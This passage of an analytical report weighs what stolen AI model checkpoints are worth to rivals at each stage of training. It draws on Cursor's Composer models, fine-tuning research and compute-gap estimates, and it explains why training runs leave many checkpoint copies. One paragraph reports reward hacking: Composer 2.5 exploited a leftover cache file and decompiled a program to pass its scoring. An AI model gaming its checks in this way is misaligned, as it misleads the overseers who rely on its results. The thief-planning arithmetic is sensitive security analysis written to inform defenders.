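By Cursor's measurements, the extra training closed about 90% of the gap between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 on CursorBench and about three-quarters of it on the other two tests. By the other developers' own figures, Composer 2 closed only about 45% of the gap on Terminal-Bench and scored less than one point higher than Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual.

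Part of the improvement therefore came from fitting the model to Cursor's software. CursorBench favours Composer 2 because the model had trained with the same tools and on similar work. This fit was Cursor's whole purpose, and co-founder Aman Sanger said openly that the model "won't help you do your taxes." A thief who wanted an equally narrow product could accept the same limits, but the case is less encouraging for anyone who wants a general model.

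Cursor did not mention Kimi when it announced Composer 2, but an outside developer identified the base within hours, according to VentureBeat. The model's name was still readable in the data Cursor's software exchanged. A careful thief would remove such a label, so the episode is weak evidence that others would easily recognise a stolen checkpoint.

After this came out, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model had gone into the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). That means Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot. Moonshot has reported training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and K2.5 on about 15 trillion more. If Robinson's quarter includes all of that training, Cursor used enough computing power to pretrain a model of this size on about 90 trillion tokens.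 That is roughly eight times the computing power used to pretrain K2-Horizon's 375B model.

Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026 and started from the same Kimi checkpoint. According to *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026), 85% of the computing power used to make it went into Cursor's own training. If the base counts for the same amount as before, Cursor nearly doubled the computing power it put in, from three times Moonshot's to almost six times.

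*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the newer model, Composer 2.5, scored 63 on an independent index of programming agents, close behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65, both at their highest settings. Composer 2.5 cost about $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7.

The base mattered more than these shares suggest. A thief in Cursor's position would save only 15% to 25% of the computing power, but also wouldn't have to learn how to pretrain a model with a trillion weights. Not having to learn this mainly saved Cursor time.

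Cursor stopped relying on borrowed models once it had better resources. It announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing power. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026). Someone else's checkpoint seems to be most useful to a company that has good engineers and customers but lacks the experience or computing power for pretraining.

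### Why Composer 2 is an easy case

Kimi K2.5 was a finished model with published documentation and public code, so Cursor did not have to work out its architecture or complete its training. A thief with a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining would also have to finish the training, but could do so during continued pretraining like Cursor's.

Cursor also had help. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership, through a reinforcement learning platform run by Fireworks AI, the company that suffered the October breach. A thief who uploaded a stolen model to such a platform would risk discovery.

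Cassano said that Cursor would otherwise have had to build its own inference system (the software that runs a model to produce text), because the open-source ones were too inefficient. He preferred to have his engineers work on training. A thief might have to use an inefficient open-source system or hire more engineers to build a better one.

Accuracy is harder to do without. During reinforcement learning, an inference system generates the model's attempts, and separate training software then calculates how to change the weights. Both calculate the probability of every token, and their results have to agree closely. But computers round numbers as they add them, so a sum depends slightly on the order in which they add them, and that order often differs between the two systems.

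In a mixture-of-experts model, such a small difference can have large effects. At each layer, Kimi K2.5 scores 384 experts for every token and uses the eight with the highest scores. If two experts have almost the same score, the inference system may use one while the training software uses the other. The training software then adjusts an expert that had no part in the attempt. Cursor dealt with this by recording which experts the inference system had used and making the training software use mostly the same ones.

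Rounding also made training fail after about a hundred steps when one number format was combined with a faster but less exact method of division. A thief working with an unpublished architecture would have to find and fix such problems without anyone else's experience to draw on. But the *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes many of the solutions, and most should carry over to other models.

A thief could start from a stronger base than Cursor did, because a leading developer's checkpoint might be better than any open-weight model. On Cursor's test of coding knowledge, Kimi K2.5 scored 83.2%, while GPT-5.4 scored 92.5%. Continued pretraining has to make up for gaps like this, so a thief who started from a better base would need less of it.

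### Developers who extend their own models

Moonshot and DeepSeek have both turned older checkpoints of their own into new products. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, accepted only text. Moonshot trained its base model further on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, and released the result as Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. The added training was almost as long as the original run, so the old checkpoint accounted for about half of K2.5's total training.

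DeepSeek needed far less data to update DeepSeek-V3, which it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens and released in December 2024. For V3.1, eight months later, it trained the V3 base model on another 630 billion tokens of texts up to 32,000 tokens long, then 209 billion tokens of texts up to 128,000 tokens long. Together these come to less than 6% of the tokens used in the original pretraining. New post-training then produced a model that could answer directly or reason at length first, and that worked better as an agent.

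Both companies had their original data, their own software and the people who had trained the earlier model, so these cases show what a checkpoint makes possible more than what a thief would achieve. They do show that a base model keeps its value for a while, since after six to eight months each company chose to build on its old checkpoint even though it could have trained a new model. A developer that stops guarding its base model once the finished product is out may leave the starting point for its next product open to theft.

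### Whether an earlier checkpoint adapts better

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that more pretraining sometimes makes a model a worse starting point for a new product. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints improved steadily with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of school science questions. It was no better than a checkpoint trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

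The researchers attribute this to growing sensitivity, meaning that as pretraining continues, the same change to the weights does more damage to what the model already knows. They showed this by adding random noise to the weights of small models (15 to 90 million weights). The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the same amount of noise raised its loss. Eventually the added damage outweighed what the model had gained from the extra training.

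They also worked through a simple mathematical case, a network with two layers that learns features of its data one after another, starting with the strongest. Let σ be the strength of the next feature, d the width of the network and γ the size of the noise. In the simplest version, learning the feature before the noise arrives changes the final loss by:

−σ² + 2dγ²σ

The first term is how much learning the feature lowers the loss, and the second is how much the noise raises it by disturbing that feature. If 2dγ² is 0.1, learning a strong feature with σ = 1 lowers the loss by 0.9, but learning a weak one with σ = 0.05 raises it by 0.0025. Since the network learns the weak features last, training beyond a certain point makes the disturbed network worse, and that point comes later when there is less noise.

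This is less useful to a thief than it seems. The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per weight. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. K2-Horizon's 375B model was pretrained on only about 40 tokens per weight, or about 630 counting only the weights used for each token. Nobody has shown that the threshold depends on this ratio, but if it does, the largest models are still well below the threshold.

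The pretraining also may not be to blame for all of the damage. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute it to learning-rate decay. Their argument depends on the sharpness of the loss, which means how steeply it rises when the weights move away from a low point. For a single weight at a distance x from the lowest point, the loss is roughly ½λx², where λ is the sharpness. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η then gives:

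x ← (1 − ηλ) x

At a learning rate of η, the weight approaches the low point only if the sharpness λ is less than 2/η. If λ is higher, each step overshoots by more than the last, so the model can't settle there. If the developer cuts the learning rate to a tenth, the model can settle where the loss is up to ten times as sharp. Fine-tuning that later moves the weight by a distance δ raises the old loss by ½λδ², so the same movement can raise it by up to ten times as much.

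Large language models are trained with Adam instead of plain gradient descent, and there is no proof that they behave this way. But Rofin and colleagues cite several studies in which sharpness rose as the learning rate fell. The idea would also explain why Yano and colleagues' undecayed models did better after fine-tuning than the decayed ones.

The two explanations are compatible. OLMo-1B's later checkpoints had seen more text and also had lower learning rates, so one cannot separate the effects of the two. Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in every run of their small models, and the longer runs still produced more sensitive models. But a longer run on such a schedule also spends more steps at low learning rates, which might make the loss sharper.

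If decay is the main cause, a thief should prefer a checkpoint from the constant phase of a run, whether early or late. By this argument, even the last pretraining checkpoint of K2-Horizon's 375B model should adapt well, while checkpoints from the end of mid-training may be more fragile.

A thief can preserve more of a model's general ability by fine-tuning it at a lower learning rate. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights each at different learning rates and compared them once they had learned the new task equally well. The models trained at lower rates had kept more of their general ability. This seems to be because larger steps disrupt the model more for the same improvement. In the first hundred steps, the change in the model's internal representations grew in proportion to step size, while the improvement on the new task grew more slowly. Many small steps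 therefore reach the same result with less disruption, although they take more computing power. Springer and colleagues warn that a rate low enough to protect old knowledge can also leave the model worse at the new task.

Composer 2 suggests a limit to these findings, because its base adapted well despite having been through a full training run. In Cursor's Qwen experiment, more pretraining on code also led to better results after reinforcement learning. Cursor trained on far more text than the fine-tuning experiments used, which gave the model time to recover, and the extra pretraining was on the same subject as the final product. A 2% or 3% difference in fine-tuning is unlikely to make a thief with enough computing power prefer an early checkpoint.

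### Taking over during reinforcement learning

A checkpoint from the middle of reinforcement learning can be useful without further training. Cassano said that the model improves very quickly at first, as it learns to do things correctly and stop imitating every kind of author it has read. Further improvement then takes a lot of computing power. By this account, someone who steals a checkpoint after the first phase gets much of the gain in reliability. A later checkpoint adds the results of a long and expensive search.

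Some of what such a checkpoint has learned is specific to its developer. Cursor trained Composer 2 with its own tools, and Cassano thought the model could use them even without instructions. A thief with different software would have to imitate those tools or retrain the model. A checkpoint may also have an unwanted behaviour that the developer has not yet noticed or corrected, such as Composer 2's long code comments.

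A thief who wants to build a different product may be better off with the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable at problems they could already solve sometimes, and adds little on hard ones. They reproduced the effect with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. If the network had first trained on data with far more of some digits than others, reinforcement learning eventually reduced the share of examples it could get right within several attempts. This did not happen to a network that started from random weights.

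The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes the opposite result, with both the average score and the score for the best of several attempts rising throughout training. This may be because Cursor added more hard problems as training went on. Nguyen and colleagues found that hard problems are the ones that extend a model's abilities, but that long training on them can make a model forget easy ones. Whether a checkpoint has become broader or narrower probably depends on the developer's choice of tasks, which a thief may not know.

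The quality of the base also affects what reinforcement learning costs. In the method Cursor adapted, the model makes a group of attempts at each task, and the software compares every attempt's reward with the average of the group:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score is 0.25. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75, which makes similar behaviour more likely, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from whether it solved the task. The table shows how often a group contains at least one success.

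| Chance of success in a single attempt | Group of 16 | Group of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 12% |
| 1% | 15% | 72% |
| 10% | 81% | Over 99.9% |

A base model that solves a task 10% of the time gives a useful signal in most groups of 16 attempts. One that solves it 1% of the time needs about eight times as many attempts to do nearly as well. An attempt at a programming task can take minutes and involve dozens of commands, so the extra attempts would be expensive for a thief with an early checkpoint. More mid-training before reinforcement learning would often be cheaper.

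A thief who wants to train the model further has to supply everything else that reinforcement learning requires. The table shows what Cursor used and what a thief might use instead.

| Requirement | Cursor's solution | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Realistic programming tasks, many of them synthetic | Public software projects |
| Scoring | Automatic tests and a reward whose details are secret | The tests that come with public software, or another model as judge |
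| Places to work | Hundreds of thousands of virtual machines in each cluster | Rented or owned servers |
| Computing power | Tens of thousands of GPUs, in several parts of the world | A smaller cluster and more time |
| Customers' reactions | Live feedback, with an updated model every few hours | None, unless the thief already has a popular product |

Programming tasks are relatively easy to obtain. Cassano said Cursor did not buy them from specialist companies because GitHub, a website where programmers share code, already has a very large supply. A model can install the software a project needs, and the project's own tests can then score the model's attempts. Cursor also makes new tasks by having an agent remove a feature from a working program. The model has to restore the feature, and the original tests check whether it works. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as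 Composer 2.

Scoring is more difficult, because models learn to exploit mistakes in it. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 once used a leftover cache file to work out what deleted code had looked like, and another time decompiled a program to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor used other AI agents to find such behaviour. A thief who did not watch for it could end up with a model that gets high rewards but is poor at real work. In fields without automatic tests, such as legal advice or scientific judgement, a thief would have to depend more on another model to grade answers or pay experts to write detailed criteria.

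The computing for reinforcement learning can be spread across several sites, because only the training itself needs a large cluster with fast connections. Cursor generated the model's attempts in smaller clusters around the world, and sometimes on machines its customers were not using. An organisation without a single very large data centre could therefore do this work, but a thief that did so would have to protect the weights it sends between sites.

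Customer feedback is the hardest part of Cursor's method to copy. Cursor improved its model using signals of whether people were happy with the model's work, but Cassano pointed out that this works only once a model is good enough for people to use. A company with a popular product would have this advantage from the start, while a thief without customers would have to rely on simulated tasks.

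## What a stolen checkpoint is worth to a rival

Cursor built Composer 2 on a model that anyone can download, and most thieves could do the same. A stolen checkpoint is therefore worth only what it adds to the best model the thief could have had without stealing. The gain is easiest to estimate in months of AI progress:

gain = lead − remaining cost − ageing

- The lead is how far the completed model would be ahead of the thief's best alternative, counted from the day of the theft. If nobody will publish an equally good model for another nine months, the lead is nine months.
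- The remaining cost is the computing power and data the thief still has to put into the checkpoint. It counts only as far as the same resources would have improved the alternative.
- Ageing is the progress the alternative makes while the thief is still working. Six months of work use up six months of the lead.

If the gain is three months, the thief's model will be better than any open-weight model for about three months. If the gain is negative, open-weight models will overtake the stolen one before the thief finishes training it. The formula leaves out the cost of the theft and the consequences of getting caught.

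### The best free alternative

For most thieves, the best alternative to a stolen checkpoint is the strongest open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open and closed models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

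Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models trailed the leading closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It measured each day's gap from the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than the best open one. The average gap rises to six months if the open model must score strictly higher.

The lag also depends on the task. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind in the length of the tasks they can complete. In hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open model trailed closed models by four months on short exercises and by almost seven months on simulated attacks against whole networks. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's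 *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure for a newer open model in October. The lag was about seven months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Comparison | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General index, December 2026 | 3 months |
| General index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
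| Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | 7 months |

These figures probably understate what a thief could gain. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise more for the public ones. It also notes that closed developers do not always release their best models, and a thief inside a developer's systems could take an unreleased one. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic made Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally at least six weeks before announcing it. Companies use their most powerful systems internally for months before release, according to Acharya and Delaney's *Managing Risks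 from Internal AI Systems*.

Some thieves have a better alternative than an open-weight model. A large AI company has its own unreleased models. Someone who only wants help with ordinary programming can pay for access to a closed model, so the stolen weights would add little. The weights are worth more to someone who wants to train the model further, run it in secret or use it for something its developer would block.

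### A run of 100 units

Suppose a training run uses 100 units of computing power, with 60 for pretraining, 5 for mid-training and 35 for post-training. The developer uses 20 units a month, so the run lasts five months. These proportions are illustrative because the leading developers do not publish theirs.

| Moment of theft | Units already spent | Units left | Developer's time left |
|---|---|---|---|
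| Halfway through pretraining | 30 | 70 | 3.5 months |
| End of pretraining | 60 | 40 | 2 months |
| Midway through post-training | 82.5 | 17.5 | 0.9 months |

Units alone would suggest that the last checkpoint is almost three times as valuable as the first. But the lead also depends on when open-weight models would catch up. Suppose the developer keeps the finished model internal for a month and a half, and open-weight models match it four months after its release. With T months of training left on the day of the theft, the lead is:

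lead = T + 1.5 + 4

That gives a lead of 9 months for the halfway checkpoint, 7.5 for the one from the end of pretraining, 6.4 for the one from post-training, 5.5 for a finished model stolen the day training ends, and 4 for a model stolen the day it is released. An earlier theft gives a longer lead because the model's release is further away, but it also leaves the thief more work to do.

These leads assume that the thief ends up with a model as good as the developer's. Without the developer's private data, the thief's model may be weaker, and open-weight models would match it sooner. If they matched it two months sooner, every lead would fall by two months. The loss is likely to be smaller for late checkpoints, which have already been trained on much of that data.

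### Thieves with less computing power

A thief who has a share f of the developer's computing power needs T/f months for work that would take the developer T months. If the remaining cost is zero for now, the gain becomes:

gain = (T + 5.5) − T/f = 5.5 − T × (1/f − 1)

If the thief has as much computing power as the developer, f is 1 and T drops out, so the thief gains 5.5 months whichever checkpoint was stolen and finishes on the same day as the developer would. If the thief has half as much, each month of work the developer had left reduces that gain by one month.

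A realistic f for a thief short of chips could be far lower. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the electrical power of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from satellite images of its cooling equipment, and which chips it contains from sales figures. They concluded that it has as much computing power as about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If f is 0.07, work that takes the developer two months would take the thief 2/0.07, or about 29 months.

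The table gives the gain in months for thieves with different amounts of computing power.

| Moment of theft | Twice the developer's | Equal | Half | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through pretraining | 7.3 | 5.5 | 2.0 | −41 |
| End of pretraining | 6.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | −21 |
| Midway through post-training | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.6 | −6 |
| Day training ends | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

A thief with less computing power than the developer does better to wait for a later checkpoint, and only one with more does best with the earliest. A thief with 7% of the developer's computing power loses about 13 months of the lead for each month of training the developer had left, so it gains only if less than about 13 days remained. Post-training K2-Horizon's 375B model took 13.3 days, so a thief who stole the last mid-training checkpoint from a similar run and repeated all of the post-training would roughly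 break even.

The 7% figure is uncertain, and it compares single sites rather than countries. Cottier and Bye's 90% interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Work that takes the developer two months would therefore take 16 to 63 months at Horinger. They also found two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. A government that could use all three would have at least 21% of Colossus 2's capacity and could do the same work in less than ten months.

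Combining sites is more practical late in a run than early, because reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining. With 21% of the developer's capacity, a thief who stole the checkpoint from midway through post-training would finish in about four months and gain about two months, instead of losing six. The same thief would still lose two months with the checkpoint from the end of pretraining.

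*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in its data and China had 15%, a ratio of about five to one, though no thief could devote a whole country's computers to one model. New chips may not narrow the gap soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

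### Taking shortcuts

A thief doesn't have to follow the developer's plan. Someone who steals the halfway checkpoint could skip the other 30 units of pretraining and go straight to mid-training. Two long-term trends give a rough idea of how much lead this would cost. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the computing power used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Meanwhile, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. That is a factor of 2.8 a year. Together, the two trends multiply effective computing power by about 11.6 a year, so a model trained with 70 units instead of 100 is behind by:

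12 × log(100/70) / log(11.6) ≈ 1.7 months

For a thief with half the developer's computing power, skipping 30 units saves three months of work and shortens the lead by 1.7 months. The gain from the halfway checkpoint rises from 2.0 months to 3.3, close to the 3.5 months gained from the checkpoint at the end of pretraining. This agrees with the finding that the second half of a long pretraining run lowers the loss only slightly.

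The thief with 7% has to cut post-training much more, from 35 units to 2. With a checkpoint from the end of mid-training, this would take about six weeks. By the same arithmetic, the result would be two months less advanced than the finished model, and the thief would gain 3.9 months. With a checkpoint from the end of pretraining, the thief would also need the 5 units of mid-training and would gain only half a month.

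Those last figures are too optimistic, because the calculation treats every unit of computing power as equally valuable. Reliability over long tasks comes mostly from post-training, and a few units may not be enough for it. But the figures do show that a slow thief would need the full 29 months only to complete the developer's whole plan, and could have something useful much sooner. Mid-training is especially valuable to such a thief, who would need more than three months to repeat it even though the developer uses only 5 units on it.

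The remaining cost, which these examples left at zero, also makes early checkpoints less attractive than finished models, which need hardly any further investment. A thief who spends 70 units finishing a stolen model could have spent them on a free model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. Cursor built on Kimi K2.5 and came close to GPT-5.4 on Cursor's own programming test in the month that OpenAI released GPT-5.4. For a narrow product like Cursor's, most of a stolen checkpoint's lead might disappear after accounting for what the same effort would have achieved with a free model.

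This makes early checkpoints less useful in practice than the table implies. They suit thieves with a lot of computing power, but those are usually companies or governments that already have a model of their own that is better than the open-weight ones. They would want the checkpoint mainly if the developer had found a much better way to pretrain. A company like Cursor before its partnership with SpaceXAI would probably gain the most from stealing an early checkpoint.

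### How stolen models age

The example assumes that open-weight models stay four months behind. If they fall further behind, a stolen model keeps its value for longer. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A thief who took a model just after such a jump could have a longer lead than average.

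The computing power already used to train a checkpoint also loses value. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, the 60 units of pretraining in the example would take only about 5 units to reproduce after 29 months. A slow thief also falls further behind as the largest data centres grow. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record size for an AI data centre had doubled every seven months since 2024. At that rate, the record would be about 17 times as high by the time the thief finished. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

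For some kinds of misuse, however, a stolen model's value depends little on whether a better model exists and mostly on whether the potential victims have prepared. A model that can help someone attack a power grid can still do so after its developer releases a better one. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to act before anyone can download the same abilities without safeguards. A theft would shorten that time for one attacker without the defenders knowing. The attacker would gain a head start that lasts until the defenders have fixed the weaknesses the model can exploit.

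### Which stage a thief would choose

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argue for guarding weights above all else because they uniquely combine everything that makes a model expensive, namely computing power, data and better algorithms. The computing for GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and for Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Reproducing the weights takes all three, but a thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, which is hard to keep secret, and the computing power to run the model, which Nevo and colleagues put at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

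The first half of this argument applies to every checkpoint, since even one from halfway through pretraining took 30 units of the developer's computing power to produce and holds what the model learned from trillions of tokens. The second half applies fully only to finished models, because an early checkpoint needs more training, which may cost more than the thief can afford. RAND's reasoning therefore supports protecting checkpoints throughout a run but does not show that they are all equally tempting to a thief.

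Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that developers protect every stage in principle, from the data through pretraining to post-training, together with the architecture and any supporting models. But it calls the weights after post-training the most likely immediate target. It does not explain why, though the example suggests a reason. A thief can use a post-trained model at once, while all but the best-equipped thieves lose part of the lead with every month of training they have to do themselves. The word "immediate" matters because a patient rival with plenty of chips may choose a different target.

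Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, is more doubtful that weights are worth stealing at all. A thief probably couldn't make money by selling access to the public, because the developer has more chips and lower costs and could respond by releasing a better model. The thief would also learn little from the weights about how to do AI research, unless the model has learned the developer's trade secrets from internal documents. Another government might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but Banerjee doubts that it is worth that much if a free model is only a few months behind. Publishing the model would harm a government's diplomatic relations, because the developer could recognise it, for example by having trained it to react to a secret phrase.

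Banerjee also lists stronger motives, including removing a model's safeguards to use it for surveillance or weapons development. A rival developer's most important motive is to speed up its own AI research with an unreleased model. If the model multiplies research speed by m and the thief has it G months before everyone else, the thief makes an extra (m − 1) × G months of progress. When G is 5.5, a multiplier of 1.2 adds about one month, and Banerjee's hypothetical multiplier of 5 would add 22 months.

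On current public measurements, a stolen model by itself is worth months. It could be worth years only if it greatly accelerated the thief's research. This may be the best way to reconcile the gap of a few months between open and closed models with the warning in *AI Security Priorities* that a theft could erase years of advantage. A thief with few chips would get a smaller speedup, because much AI research consists of experiments that need computing power. The speedup also depends on the model working reliably for long periods, which gives a thief another reason to prefer a finished or nearly finished model. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* also treats the theft of internal models as more dangerous than the theft of public ones.

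A thief with plenty of computing power might gain more from the developer's methods than from any checkpoint. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that stolen methods could save a rival years of work and that they leak more easily than weights, through documents, code and conversations. Unlike a checkpoint, which improves one model, a better training method improves every model the thief makes from then on. Weights reveal some of the methods used to train them, but a thief who can copy checkpoints may well be able to copy the training code too.

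### Stealing again, or waiting for the final model

A thief with lasting access can steal more than one checkpoint. In the two months the developer takes to do the last 40 units of the run, a thief with 7% of the developer's computing power could do fewer than 3, so the thief would do much better to wait and steal the final weights. An early copy would still be useful, because the thief could get the architecture and software working on it and then use the final weights without delay.

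This plan is risky if the thief may lose access before the run ends. Banerjee notes that developers would tighten security after discovering a theft, so an attacker might get only one chance, but adds that attackers may well get many because security is so difficult. A thief with half the developer's computing power gains 3.5 months from the checkpoint at the end of pretraining and 5.5 months from the finished model. If that thief expects only one chance, waiting is better when the probability of still being able to take the finished model is above 3.5/5.5, or 64%.

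A thief who can steal more than once can take an early copy as insurance, but doing so may alert the developer. Suppose a thief who waits has an 80% chance of getting the finished model, and taking an early copy carries a 20% risk of losing access. Taking the early copy then lowers the chance of getting the finished model to 64%. The thief with half the developer's computing power should still try to take both, for an expected gain of 0.64 × 5.5 + 0.36 × 3.5, or 4.8 months, compared with 4.4 from waiting. A thief with 7% of the developer's computing power who could not finish the early copy in time would expect only 3.5 months from trying to take both and should wait. These probabilities are invented, but the difference between the two thieves does not depend on the exact values.

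The developer's security also affects the thief's choice. If tighter security around the finished model cuts the chance of stealing it from 80% to 40%, waiting is worth only 2.2 months to the thief with half the computing power. The less protected checkpoint from the end of pretraining, worth 3.5 months, is then the better target.

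## Why a training run leaves so many copies

A thief needs only one copy of a checkpoint, and a large run can leave hundreds. The training software saves the model so that the run can recover from failures, engineers keep old versions in case they need them, and other teams take copies to test or build on. These practices are reasonable, but they spread the model across many machines, often at several sites and sometimes at other companies.

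### Saving often enough to survive failures

When a fault stops the run, the software loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since it was saved. Saving more often leaves less work to repeat but takes more time.

John Young published a formula for the best compromise in 1974, long before large language models, and John Daly refined it in 2006. Suppose that each save halts the run for a time δ, that the run saves at intervals of τ, and that failures come at random, on average a time M apart. The share of time lost is roughly:

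δ/τ + τ/(2M)

Saving takes up δ/τ of the time. Repeated work takes up τ/(2M), because a failure comes on average halfway between two saves. The total is lowest when these two losses are equal, which gives the Young–Daly rule:

τ = √(2δM)

In 2024, Meta reported that the training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on up to 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every 3.1 hours. At that rate, if each save halted the run for 30 seconds, the best interval between saves would be 817 seconds, or about 14 minutes. The table compares this interval with others and leaves out the time needed to restart.

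| Interval | Lost to saving | Lost to repeated work | Total lost | Checkpoints in 54 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10.0% | 1.3% | 11.3% | 15,600 |
| 14 minutes | 3.7% | 3.7% | 7.3% | 5,700 |
| 30 minutes | 1.7% | 8.1% | 9.7% | 2,600 |
| 1 hour | 0.8% | 16.2% | 17.0% | 1,300 |

Larger clusters fail more often. One with 100,000 equally reliable chips would have a failure about every 30 minutes. The best interval between checkpoints would fall to five and a half minutes, and the run would still lose 18% of its time. Developers therefore try to make saving faster. The chips can copy their data into the servers' ordinary memory within seconds, then resume training while the software writes it to disk. If that cut each halt to 3 seconds, the loss would fall to about 6%, but the best interval would fall to under two minutes, so the run would produce more checkpoints.

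*K2-Horizon* provides more recent figures. During the 57,000 steps of mid-training, the 375B model's run went back to a checkpoint 33 times, or once every 1,727 steps on average. The software saved about every 250 steps. If the interruptions came at random moments, each would have lost at least 125 steps of work on average, and together they would have lost about 7% of the work. By the Young–Daly rule, 250 steps is the best interval only if a save takes as long as 18 steps. If a save took as long as two steps, the best interval would be 83 steps. The K2 Team could probably have saved more often, but they chose the interval mainly to make rollbacks convenient.

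### What developers keep

To recover from a hardware fault, the software needs only the latest complete checkpoint, which it must keep until the next save finishes. At one save every 250 steps, the 375B model's pretraining and mid-training would have produced about 2,000 checkpoints, not counting those from abandoned attempts. The software deleted most of the older ones as it saved new ones.

Engineers keep more checkpoints because problems in the training itself sometimes force them to go back further than the latest one. The K2 Team's deepest rollback of the 375B model went back 4,217 steps, or about 17 saves. For the 7B model, it was 22,124 steps, or about 88 saves. Keeping 88 recent checkpoints would take a lot of storage, so the team probably relied on milestones, checkpoints it kept permanently, usually one every 5,000 steps.

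Developers keep milestones mainly for evaluation. Saving one every 5,000 steps gives about 101 over the 507,000 steps of pretraining and mid-training. The team also kept some checkpoints in between, including three of the four it averaged at the end of pretraining. A developer who plans to average checkpoints has to keep several recent ones even if the hardware never fails.

Rollbacks leave more copies because when engineers return to an older checkpoint, the later ones stay in storage until deleted. The deepest rollback would have left about 16 of these abandoned checkpoints, with the same step numbers as checkpoints saved later on the successful path. They are easy to overlook because nobody plans to use them again.

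Storage is so cheap compared with training that developers have little reason to delete checkpoints. A set of 101 resumable checkpoints, at about 4.55 TB each, takes up 460 TB. If cloud storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping them costs about $9,200 a month. A cluster of 2,048 chips at $2 per chip-hour costs that much in a little over two hours. At these illustrative prices, using an old checkpoint once to save half a day of training could pay for months of storage.

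Old checkpoints can also be useful long after a run ends, as Moonshot's and DeepSeek's later products show. Researchers can compare checkpoints from different stages of training to study how abilities develop, for example using K2-Horizon's 380 published checkpoints and the logs of 58 training runs that come with them. Of those checkpoints, 68 are from the 375B model, about a thirtieth of the number the software must have written for it.

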